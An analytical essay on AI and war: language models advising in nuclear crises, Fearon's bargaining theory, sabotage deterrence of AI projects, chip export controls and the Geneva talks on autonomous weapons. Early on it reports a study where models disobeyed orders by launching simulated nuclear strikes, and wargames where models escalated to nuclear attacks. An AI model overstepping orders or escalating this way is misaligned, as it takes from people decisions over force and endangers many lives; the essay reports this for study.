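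Language models could influence decisions in a crisis even if, as others reply, they only advise, because an adviser affects which options a leader sees. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States, Russia and China, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Rivera and colleagues warn that people with too much information to absorb may come to follow a model's advice with little thought. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much, makes that plausible, though none of these experiments measured what a real commander does after reading a model's recommendation. A bad recommendation could also help if it prompts debate among the staff.

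The distinction between advice and command matters more if armed forces let models act. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which models disobeyed orders by launching simulated nuclear strikes.

### When both sides have an adviser

An adviser that seems safe on its own can be dangerous when it faces another, as with automated weapons in a flash war. If each side's adviser recommends going one step beyond the rival's last move, the two sides reach the top of a 30-step escalation ladder after 30 moves, although neither adviser recommended a large jump.

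The risk from errors also grows with the number of decisions. Suppose an AI adviser recommends a dangerous step in 5% of decisions and its government always follows the advice. Over ten decisions, the chance of at least one dangerous step is 40%. If both sides use such advisers, it is 64%, and if the advisers are fast enough to make 50 decisions each before leaders step in, it is 99%. If people on both sides catch nine in ten of the dangerous recommendations, the chance over ten decisions each falls to about 10%. These figures assume that decisions are independent, but in a real crisis one dangerous step would probably make the next more likely.

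In one of Payne's scenarios, which tests whether a country will stand by its allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond talk of using nuclear weapons. The game between GPT-5.2 and Claude escalated to a nuclear attack on a military base, and the game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities. Each result comes from a single game, but they suggest that restraint by one side is not enough to prevent escalation.

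Competition could also affect which models governments choose. GPT-5.2 was restrained in the games without deadlines and lost to every rival, while Claude escalated further and won all six of its games against other models. Two rival defence ministries that picked their advisers by results in such games would both pick Claude. Each would then face a rival with an aggressive adviser, even if both would have preferred two cautious ones. A ministry can avoid this by not judging a model's advice by how much territory it wins in a game.

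Letting the advisers talk to each other may not help. Cobben and colleagues tested this by having language models play chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. When models heard that the other side would swerve, they often drove straight on, and crashes rose from 6% to 26%. A trusted mediator that privately recommended an action to each side helped more than any other remedy they tried, raising the share of best joint outcomes across all the games by 31 percentage points.

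### What to test before deployment

A useful test would examine the exact system that officers will use, including its instructions, documents and tools, because any of these can change the advice. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating every question, shuffling the options, varying the country and checking whether the list omits an answer the model would give if it could answer freely. In their arms control scenarios, when models could reject the listed options, they did so in 14 of 24 cases and each time proposed cooperation with conditions, which a test offering only "cooperate" and "do not cooperate" would miss.

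The number of runs matters because the worst errors may be rare. If a model makes no dangerous recommendation in ten runs, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 such runs the upper limit is 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%. These limits apply only to situations like those in the test, so testers would need to vary deadlines, languages and the reliability of the intelligence.

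Tests should include some scenarios where backing down works best and others where standing firm does. Otherwise a model could pass by always recommending restraint, even though constant restraint might tempt an aggressor. The scenarios should also include false alarms and opponents that run on other models, since tests against a copy of the same model don't show how different models interact. Human experts should answer the same questions for comparison, because a model that recommends a nuclear threat in 10% of cases is more alarming if experts do so in 1% than if they do so in 15%.

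The most informative part of the testing would compare officers who have the model's advice with officers who do not. If officers reliably reject a model's poor advice, the harm is mostly wasted time. If they follow it, the Pentagon should keep the model out of crisis planning, even if it writes well. Testers would have to repeat the work for each new version, which would be hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's aim of fielding new models within 30 days of release. None of the studies above covers the models released in autumn 2026.

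## How shifting power and uncertainty could lead to war

Bad advice can lead a government into a war it would otherwise have avoided, but well-advised governments also go to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why they do, since war destroys things both sides value. Both sides would be better off agreeing beforehand to whatever settlement they would reach by fighting.

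### Why a bargain should beat fighting

Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 1 in total, such as a piece of territory. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and war costs each side 0.1. Fighting is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A on average, and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than war. The width of this range, 0.2, is the sum of the two sides' costs.

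This assumes that the states can divide what they are fighting over. Fearon points out that when they can't divide something, such as a throne, governments can usually add money or concessions on other issues. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible things are really about trust, because two states could draw lots for a throne if each believed the loser would accept the result.

When both sides expect smaller losses from war, they have less room for agreement. Suppose governments A and B are dividing something worth 1 to each of them, and A has a 60% chance of winning it all in a war. If war would also inflict losses of 0.1 on each side, both prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. If uncrewed weapons cut those losses to 0.02, the range shrinks to between 0.58 and 0.62. Peaceful splits still exist, but the two governments are more likely to fail to agree on one.

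Fearon finds two main reasons why bargaining fails when leaders are rational and would themselves suffer from a war. Each side may have private information that it has reason to hide or distort, or one side may be unable to promise credibly that it will keep a deal. He thinks irrational leaders and leaders who leave the suffering to others are also important in practice, but he sets them aside.

### Strength that a rival cannot see

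Suppose A thinks it has a 0.8 chance of winning a war, while B thinks A's chance is 0.4. Each side expects losses from fighting worth 0.1 of what they are dividing. A will then accept no less than 0.7, and B will concede no more than 0.5, so no split satisfies both. With these losses, this happens whenever A's estimate of its chance exceeds B's by more than 0.2.

The two governments could compare what they know, but each may exaggerate its strength to get a better deal or conceal it to keep the advantage of surprise. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan. Japan's chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan wanted a compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but explaining why it might win would have revealed its plans, and the Russians would have had little reason to believe the explanation. Russia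 refused to make real concessions, and Japan attacked.

States can also misjudge a rival's willingness to fight. In July 1914, Russian officials warned Germany that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Germany could not tell from the warning whether Russia would fight, because Russia would have said the same if it were bluffing.

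AI makes it harder for governments to judge a rival's military strength. Scharre noted that they cannot count software the way they count aircraft, and a government that showed off its swarm software or cyber weapons would help its rival copy or counter them. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems, so both sides might expect to win.

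Governments may also find it harder to show resolve with uncrewed forces. Fearon notes that a signal is informative only if a bluffing state would hesitate to send it. A government that sends a warship with 300 sailors into disputed waters risks their lives. If it sends an uncrewed boat instead, it risks some money, so its rival learns less about how far it would go.

Doubt can also discourage war. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon suggests that cyber operations could be "a mild force for peace" if they leave both sides unsure that their own systems will work. War becomes more likely if each side doubts its rival's software but trusts its own. In his earlier paper, Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders became less confident of victory because an adversary refused to back down. Overconfidence may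 therefore cause more disagreements about who would win than secrecy does, in which case better intelligence would only partly help.

### Fighting before the balance shifts

War can also happen when both sides agree about their relative strength but expect it to change. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because the side gaining power cannot credibly promise to keep it later.

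Suppose two states divide something worth 1 in each of two periods. One state is declining, so its chance of winning a war falls from p1 now to p2 later. If they fight now, the winner gets everything in both periods and each side loses c per period, so war now is worth 2(p1 − c) to the declining state.

If that state waits, the most its rival can offer is everything in the first period, worth 1. In the second period the rival is stronger and has no reason to offer more than p2 − c, which is what the declining state could get by fighting then. The declining state therefore fights now if

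2(p1 − c) > 1 + (p2 − c)

With c = 0.1, a steep decline leads to war and a milder one does not:

| Declining state's chance of winning | Value of war now | Most it can get from peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 0.8 to 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.0 | War |
| Falls from 0.6 to 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | Peace |

In the first case, both states would be better off if the rising one could make a binding promise to be generous later, but no court or world government can enforce such a promise. Even if the declining state does not fear an invasion, it worries about the terms it would later have to accept to keep the peace. German leaders in 1914 expected a stronger Russia to push harder in the Balkans, where it could destabilise their ally Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody could have enforced that promise.

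Fearon's own version has no final period and counts the cost of war only once. Smaller shifts can cause war in this version because the loss of power lasts. A state that values each period at 90% of the one before would also fight over the fall in its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.3. The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the state's chance fell from 0.8 to 0.1 in steps of 0.01, it would never fight, because at each step its rival could give up enough to make peace the better choice.

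This is why some people worry about a sudden lead in AI. They expect that AI that can do AI research by itself could quickly improve into superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was a year from superintelligence, they might see China as the declining state in the first row of the table. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's mechanisms and finds a significant risk of war before any state reaches superintelligence, mostly because of the commitment problem.

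The cost of a war between nuclear powers is a strong reason to doubt that a state would start one because it expects to lose power. In the two-period model, peace is always worth at least 1 to the declining state, because its rival can offer it everything in the first period. If the cost of war, c, is above 0.3, a state with an 80% chance of winning gets less than 1 from war, so it does not fight, however much power it expects to lose. A nuclear exchange would cost far more than that. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, but did not do so.

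Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that a state would attack a rival's AI programme. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy the programme. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, writes in the Perry World House volume that how close leaders believe such AI to be matters more than how close it is. A false rumour of a breakthrough could therefore be as dangerous as a real one.

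### Could AI find submarines and missile launchers?

Nuclear weapons deter an attack only if enough of them would survive it. To survive, submarines hide in the ocean and truck-mounted missiles move around, so a state that could find them all might be able to disarm its rival. LawAI, a research institute, cites the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligent AI could locate a rival's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. LawAI is unsure whether he is right.

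Pruet and colleagues offer a thought experiment, rather than a forecast, in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, the technology would have made a century of progress at the earlier pace, before the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment. A navy could then find that the submarines it had designed to stay hidden could be detected.

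Fearon thinks states could counter these threats. An attacker has to destroy nearly everything at once, using thousands of parts that it can never test together. Suppose a country has twelve missile submarines and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each. The chance of destroying all twelve is 54%, and even at 99% each it is only 89%. One surviving submarine could still destroy many cities. This calculation assumes the submarines' fates are independent, which may understate the attacker's chance of success, because a single breakthrough in sensing could expose the whole fleet.

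The defender can also make the attacker's task harder by deploying decoys, keeping bombers in the air, and cutting its nuclear command systems off from outside networks. Fearon mentions a colleague's suggestion that submarines could hide in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies cannot follow. Even a perfect missile shield would not end the threat, since a state could send its weapons by sea or smuggle them into the enemy's country in advance. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently partly because of worries about American missile defences.

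This is a good argument against expecting one country to disarm another with AI, but it is less reassuring about how states would behave while they adapt. New submarines take many years to build, and a country with a small arsenal has fewer weapons to spare if AI improves faster than its defences. Some countermeasures are themselves dangerous. Fearon notes that a state could program its missiles before launch so that no enemy could take control of them, but then the state could not recall them either.

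The more likely danger is a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. In the earlier example, two states dispute something worth 1, and war costs each of them 0.1. If A's chance of winning is 0.65 when it attacks first and 0.55 when B does, the range of stable shares for A shrinks from 0.5–0.7 to 0.55–0.65. If those chances are 0.7 and 0.5, the range disappears, because under any split at least one side would do no worse by attacking. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage alone has caused wars, since even the leaders of 1914 did not reason that way. He thinks it narrows the range of deals and so makes other problems harder to solve. Rendall and colleagues warn that an unfounded fear of a first strike could also make states quick to fire.

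### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A government that fears a rival's AI project could sabotage it rather than go to war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the threat of sabotage already deters states from trying to dominate the world with AI, or soon will. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. In their view, states will act to stop a rival's superintelligence because it threatens them whether or not the rival keeps control of it.

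They describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. Spy on the developer's staff, devices and offices.
2. Secretly degrade the training of the AI or make its chips fail more often.
3. Openly attack data centres or their power plants through computer networks.
4. Bomb the data centres or power plants.
5. Threaten things that have nothing to do with AI.

They argue that sabotage is fairly easy because large data centres stand above ground and cannot be defended against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long. To keep the threat of sabotage from causing a wider war, they want states to explain in advance what they would do at each step, put data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them. They also want states to avoid fortifying their AI projects, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles.

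In the bargaining model, a credible threat of sabotage could make preventive war less likely. If the declining state knows it can stop its rival's sudden gain in power later, it no longer expects its chance of winning to fall sharply, so it has less reason to fight now. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* starts with the prior question of whether China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If Chinese leaders expect only a moderate loss, they have much less reason to risk an attack.

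Critics doubt that states could agree on what would trigger sabotage. MIRI, an AI safety research institute, argues in *Refining MAIM* that the proposal lacks clear red lines that states could monitor. Wildeford makes a similar point in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* and contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, whose use is unmistakable.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the point at which AI does AI research fully autonomously is a useful red line. They add that a threat can work without a precise trigger. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how devastating, and no one has taken down the American power grid. This is a reasonable point, but an attack on a power grid is sudden, while companies hand research over to AI gradually, so a state could cross the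 line without anyone, including its own government, being sure when. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this handover may already be visible in how much AI engineering relies on coding agents.

Detection is also difficult. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique, thinks the final sprint to superintelligence could take days or weeks, too little time for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that inspections would let states set red lines earlier, with more margin. So the scheme would work best between rivals that already accept inspections. Without inspections, a government has to rely on spies, and it may attack prematurely because it fears waiting too long.

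Sabotage could itself start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja report that Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND warn of attacks based on poor intelligence and call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race creates these dangers with or without their proposal, and that agreed steps make escalation less likely. They may be right that states would consider sabotage anyway, but a government that has publicly promised to attack a rival's data centres will find it harder to hold back when the evidence is weak.

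Rehman and colleagues also question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose a state would gain 100 from dominance and lose 5 if its project were sabotaged, and sabotage works nine times in ten. Pursuing dominance then yields 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 on average, so the state tries. If rivals follow successful sabotage with a punishment worth 10, the average falls to −3.5 and the state holds back. But the extra punishment escalates the conflict towards war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful if it only slowed a determined state, which would have to spend money on protection instead of research.

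Critics of deterrence by sabotage at RAND prefer to make AI projects hard to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient, and Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint. Resilience makes a preventive attack less tempting because it is less likely to succeed, but it also protects a state that is trying to dominate the others. The choice between sabotage and resilience depends on whether war or domination is the greater danger. I lean towards resilience for now, because sabotage could start a war, while a leap to dominance through AI remains hypothetical. My view would change if governments had good evidence that such a leap was near. Agreed limits on advanced AI could reduce both dangers if rivals could check that the limits were being kept.

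### Chip export controls

A country can use export controls to slow a rival without attacking it. The most capable AI needs huge numbers of advanced chips, and companies in the United States and a few friendly countries dominate their supply. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to build an AI model and its scores on standard tests. They discuss chip controls mainly as a way to keep AI from terrorists and rogue states, but the United States also uses them to hold back China.

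Chinese companies have got around the controls by renting computing power in other countries, and some flew suitcases of hard drives abroad to use chips there, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Perry World House volume. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*. The Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to unnamed sources quoted in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

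Whether denial makes war less likely depends on which state is rising. If China would otherwise overtake the United States, slowing it reduces any American temptation to attack first. If the United States is already pulling ahead, the controls speed up China's relative decline. Suppose China's chance of winning a war would fall from 0.65 to 0.3 without controls and to 0.1 with them. At c = 0.1, the two-period model predicts peace without controls and war with them, though the cost of a nuclear war would again change that result.

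The American oil embargo of 1941 is a worrying precedent for restricting chip sales to China. It was meant to restrain Japan, but Japanese leaders watched their reserves run down and decided to attack while they still could. Unlike with oil, a country does not use up chips by running them, and China can make less advanced ones itself. But much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims. A war there would cut off everyone who depends on its factories, and restricting what China can buy from them reduces what it would lose.

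The controls also have little effect on many of the weapons now in use. A $100 module that steers a drone through jamming does not need a data centre. The controls are therefore more likely to delay advanced planning, cyber and research systems than to reduce the number of autonomous drones. The delay is useful if governments use it for testing or negotiation, but much less so if they use it to widen their lead.

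### Do arms races lead to war?

Political scientists have looked for a link between arms races and war in two centuries of data. Michael Wallace, whose definition of an arms race Scharre uses, found a strong link in a 1979 study of 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. Paul Diehl repeated the study in 1983 with different methods and found a much weaker link.

| Study | Disputes after an arms build-up that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
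|---|---|---|
| Wallace (1979) | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl (1983) | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |

Much of the difference comes from the world wars. Wallace counted each pair of opponents separately, so a single war could supply many cases, while Diehl combined the pairs. Diehl also defined a build-up more simply, as both states raising military spending by at least 8% a year over the previous three years. His result rests on so few cases that one fewer war after a build-up would lower his 25% to 17%, barely above the rate for other disputes.

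Susan Sample re-examined the disagreement in 1997. She found that disputes were more likely to become wars after both sides had built up their forces, but she saw little sign of this among major powers in the nuclear age. This exception is relevant to the United States and China because both have nuclear weapons. It may mean that nuclear weapons make leaders cautious even during an arms race, though there have been too few crises between nuclear powers to be sure.

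These studies share a selection problem because they start with disputes. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals build up their forces and 100 do not. Of the pairs that arm, 10 get into a serious dispute and 5 of those go to war. Of the others, 40 get into a serious dispute and 8 of those go to war. The pairs that armed had fewer wars, but a researcher who looks only at disputes would conclude that arming is dangerous, because half of the disputes after a build-up ended in war, compared with a fifth of the rest.

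In 2005, Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison studied arms races between long-standing rivals, including arms races that were not followed by a dispute. They found that disputes and wars were both more likely when rivals had been in an arms race, which is evidence against the idea that arming usually keeps the peace. The finding does not show that arms races cause war, because states arm when they expect to fight, and hostility could therefore produce both. Researchers can control for past disputes, but they cannot measure what leaders privately expected.

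The evidence therefore supports treating an arms race as a warning sign, but it is weaker support for the claim that slowing one would prevent a war. The evidence is weaker still for AI, because all these studies measured military budgets or forces, and a change in software might not show up in either.

### When strength deters

Fearon's model can also support the view that a strong military keeps the peace. Suppose two states each hold half of what they dispute, and one falls so far behind in military AI that its rival would have a 70% chance of winning a war. If the rival's losses from fighting would equal 10% of the disputed value, war is worth 60% of that value to the rival, more than the 50% it has now. The weaker state must then give something up or expect an attack. If it catches up enough to lower the rival's chance of winning to 55%, war is worth only 45% to the rival, and the peace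 holds.

Fearon uses North Korea as his example for nuclear weapons. It has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make an invasion very unlikely. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not been able to make North Korea give up its own.

AI may also strengthen conventional deterrence. Fearon guesses that it will favour defenders once both sides have it, as drones seem to have done in Ukraine. He notes that American forces in the western Pacific are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, and that the United States could make those forces safer by spreading them among submarines, bombers and mobile launchers. Forces that can survive an attack give a rival less reason to strike first, and they don't have to threaten the rival's nuclear weapons.

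A build-up can also go too far. If the state that was behind keeps arming until its rival's chance of winning falls to 0.3, war is worth 0.6 to the state that armed, and its rival has reason to fear an attack. A build-up deters best when it brings each side's military power back into line with what that side already holds. That balance is hard to reach when neither government can measure the other's software.

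Deterrence also requires a rival to know about a country's strength, so a secret AI system that would defeat an invasion cannot discourage one. Armed forces could demonstrate what such a system can do without revealing its code, for example by inviting foreign observers to watch mobile launchers evade a mock attack.

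## Treaties on autonomous weapons and how they could be verified

A government that cannot measure a rival's software also has trouble checking whether the rival is keeping promises about it. This is a serious obstacle to a treaty on autonomous weapons. Diplomats have discussed such a treaty in Geneva since 2014, and on 21 November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years on a text, without deciding whether it would be binding.

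### What a treaty would prohibit and regulate

Most supporters of a treaty want a two-tier approach that bans some autonomous weapons and sets conditions for using the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, proposed an influential version in 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons that attack people, and any whose effects users cannot adequately understand or predict. Armed forces could use other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. They would also have to limit the duration and area of each attack, keep the weapons away from civilians, and have someone ready to intervene.

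How much this would change depends on the definition. UN guidance describes autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, according to the legal news site Jurist. Applied to systems already in use or in development, that definition and the ICRC's rules would give roughly these results:

| System | Autonomous weapon? | Under the ICRC's rules |
|---|---|---|
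| Phalanx gun in automatic mode, firing at missiles | Yes | Legal within limits |
| Harpy, which attacks enemy radars | Yes | Legal if users limit where and how long it searches |
| Drone that picks out soldiers and attacks them by itself | Yes | Banned |
| Drone that keeps flying at a target its pilot marked | No | Not covered |
| Software that recommends targets to an officer, such as Lavender | No | Not covered |

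The bottom row shows a large gap, because even a completely successful treaty on autonomous weapons could leave the AI-assisted targeting used in Gaza and Iran unchanged.

A definition can also be so narrow that a ban has little effect. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, indiscriminate, free of any human control, impossible to stop and able to learn by themselves. Hardly any commander wants a weapon that nobody can stop, so the ban would barely constrain China or protect anyone else.

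### Twelve years of talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The convention is a framework, with its rules on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, set out in protocols. Its members last adopted a protocol in 2003. They held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

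In 2023 the members told the group to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, then wrote and revised a draft known as the rolling text (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). In September 2025, 42 states declared it a good enough basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states had done so, including 66 CCW members, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026).

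Progress within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) was slower. Its annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, and delegations skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The following week, In den Bosch summarised it for delegates in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The agreed elements describe what a lethal autonomous weapon is and affirm that the laws of war apply to it. They require enough human judgement and control to comply with those laws. They also include measures to reduce risks and hold people responsible, but his summary doesn't mention inspections.

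In den Bosch called the report "a monumental result", but Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced sweeping changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Three days before the vote, Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or a stronger version, arguing that anything less would undo years of progress.

UN General Assembly resolutions do not bind states to new rules, but the votes show how few states oppose negotiations. In 2025, 156 states backed a resolution asking members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to finish the elements of a possible agreement "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in a General Assembly committee for starting negotiations, 9 abstained and 5 voted against. The five were the United States, Russia,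 Israel, Belarus and North Korea, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

Support for binding rules is narrower than that vote suggests. The resolution called for "an instrument", which could be a set of voluntary guidelines. During the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states, about half the world's countries, that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

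### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Before the review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within 2027 (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the subject, instead proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end of that period.

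The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda the same day. Early in the week, a clear majority supported Schialer's proposal. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened to it. Magnus Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. His judgements are therefore partisan, but he records the changes of wording in detail.

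| Time | What the experts would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" (undecided) | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" (undecided) |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus | An instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
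| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate, by consensus | An instrument |

Delegates said informally that Russia's chief negotiator claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. Under the mandate, the experts will draft a text in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

Switzerland, which presided over the talks, called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a press release (quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. A diplomat from a country that wants such rules told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse" (*States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028*, 2026).

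The change of verb probably matters less than the headlines implied. The group works by consensus, so Russia could have blocked a binding text in 2028 even under a mandate to "negotiate". Losing the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" may be more damaging, since it described the two-tier approach. Without it, opponents can argue that a text with no prohibitions would fulfil the mandate.

### Why the United States and Russia object

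Russia's delegate said at the September meeting that the laws of war already apply fully to weapons that use AI, and that he saw no convincing case for extra restrictions or prohibitions. He also said autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that war does. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form that control takes.

The United States prefers voluntary norms to a treaty. In a 2018 paper for the talks, American officials argued that autonomous functions can make weapons more accurate and spare civilians, so an early ban could block these improvements. Reuters reported that Israel also opposed binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives a simpler explanation, that Russia and the United States are leading developers of these weapons and want fewer restrictions.

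China and Britain took a middle position in their September statements. China supported developing rules within the convention and asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate. Britain wanted a mandate that could keep broad support. Neither called for a binding treaty in those statements.

The opponents are right that existing law covers a good deal. A commander who releases a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians is already breaking the law, whether a person or a program aims it. But the law sets no standard for how reliably software must recognise a tank before anyone may use it, and no limit on how long a drone may search alone. A treaty could set such rules. If every state sets its own standard of human control, as Russia proposes, no state can show that another has violated it.

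The argument about accuracy also has some force, because a drone that recognises a school bus could abort an attack when a pilot who has lost the video link could not. It is a stronger argument against banning all autonomy than against the two-tier approach, which would still allow autonomous weapons that attack tanks or missiles. Jamming may matter more to Russia and Ukraine than either argument, because while the war lasts, neither wants to give up drones that work without a radio link.

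### Consensus or a majority

The CCW's members could have chosen a decision rule other than consensus. If each of 128 states were 99% likely to accept a strong text, and they decided independently, the chance that all of them accepted it would be only 28%. If a two-thirds majority were enough, approval would be almost certain. Real vetoes are less random, since they come mostly from states with something to lose, whose weapons also matter most.

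Consensus can still produce strong rules. In 1995 the parties to the CCW banned lasers designed to blind people, before armies had fielded them widely, and the United States, Russia and China all joined the ban. But blinding lasers added little to what armies could already do with rifles, and armed forces expect much more from autonomy.

Twice, governments that wanted a stronger treaty negotiated one outside the CCW. In 1996 the convention tightened its rules on landmines without banning them. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate a ban, and they adopted the Mine Ban Treaty in Oslo eleven months later. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, but it had no veto because the conference could decide by a two-thirds vote. It withdrew when the others refused. After CCW members failed in 2006 to agree on negotiations over cluster munitions, which scatter many small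 bombs, Norway led a similar process that produced a treaty in 15 months.

| Treaty | How states agreed on it | Main states outside | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Consensus | Israel | Almost none |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Consensus | Israel, Egypt, North Korea | Declarations and inspections |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Separate talks with a two-thirds rule | United States, Russia, China, India | Mostly self-reporting |
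| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | Separate talks with a two-thirds rule | United States, Russia, China, Ukraine | Mostly self-reporting |

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines, and legal trade in them has almost stopped. The Landmine Monitor, which tracks the treaty for the groups that campaigned for it, recorded about 9,000 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 1999, about 3,500 in 2013 and more than 6,000 in 2024. Much of the later rise came from wars in Syria, Ukraine and Myanmar and from homemade mines laid by armed groups that no treaty binds. The earlier fall was partly due to mine clearance and the end of some wars, not only to the ban.

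The treaty influenced some states that never joined. The United States, for example, hardly used anti-personnel mines for decades after 1991, though it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. Russia, which also never joined, has laid them across Ukraine on a huge scale. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared a Russian invasion. A ban that a state's main rival has not joined becomes hard to keep when that rival no longer seems peaceful.

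The record on cluster munitions is similar. Members of the treaty banning them have destroyed all the stocks they declared, nearly 1.5 million munitions containing some 179 million small bombs, and the last American manufacturer stopped making cluster munitions in 2016. But Russia and Ukraine, which are both outside the treaty, have used them since 2022, and the United States supplied some of Ukraine's. Recorded casualties rose above 1,100 in 2022, the most in any year since monitoring of the treaty began.

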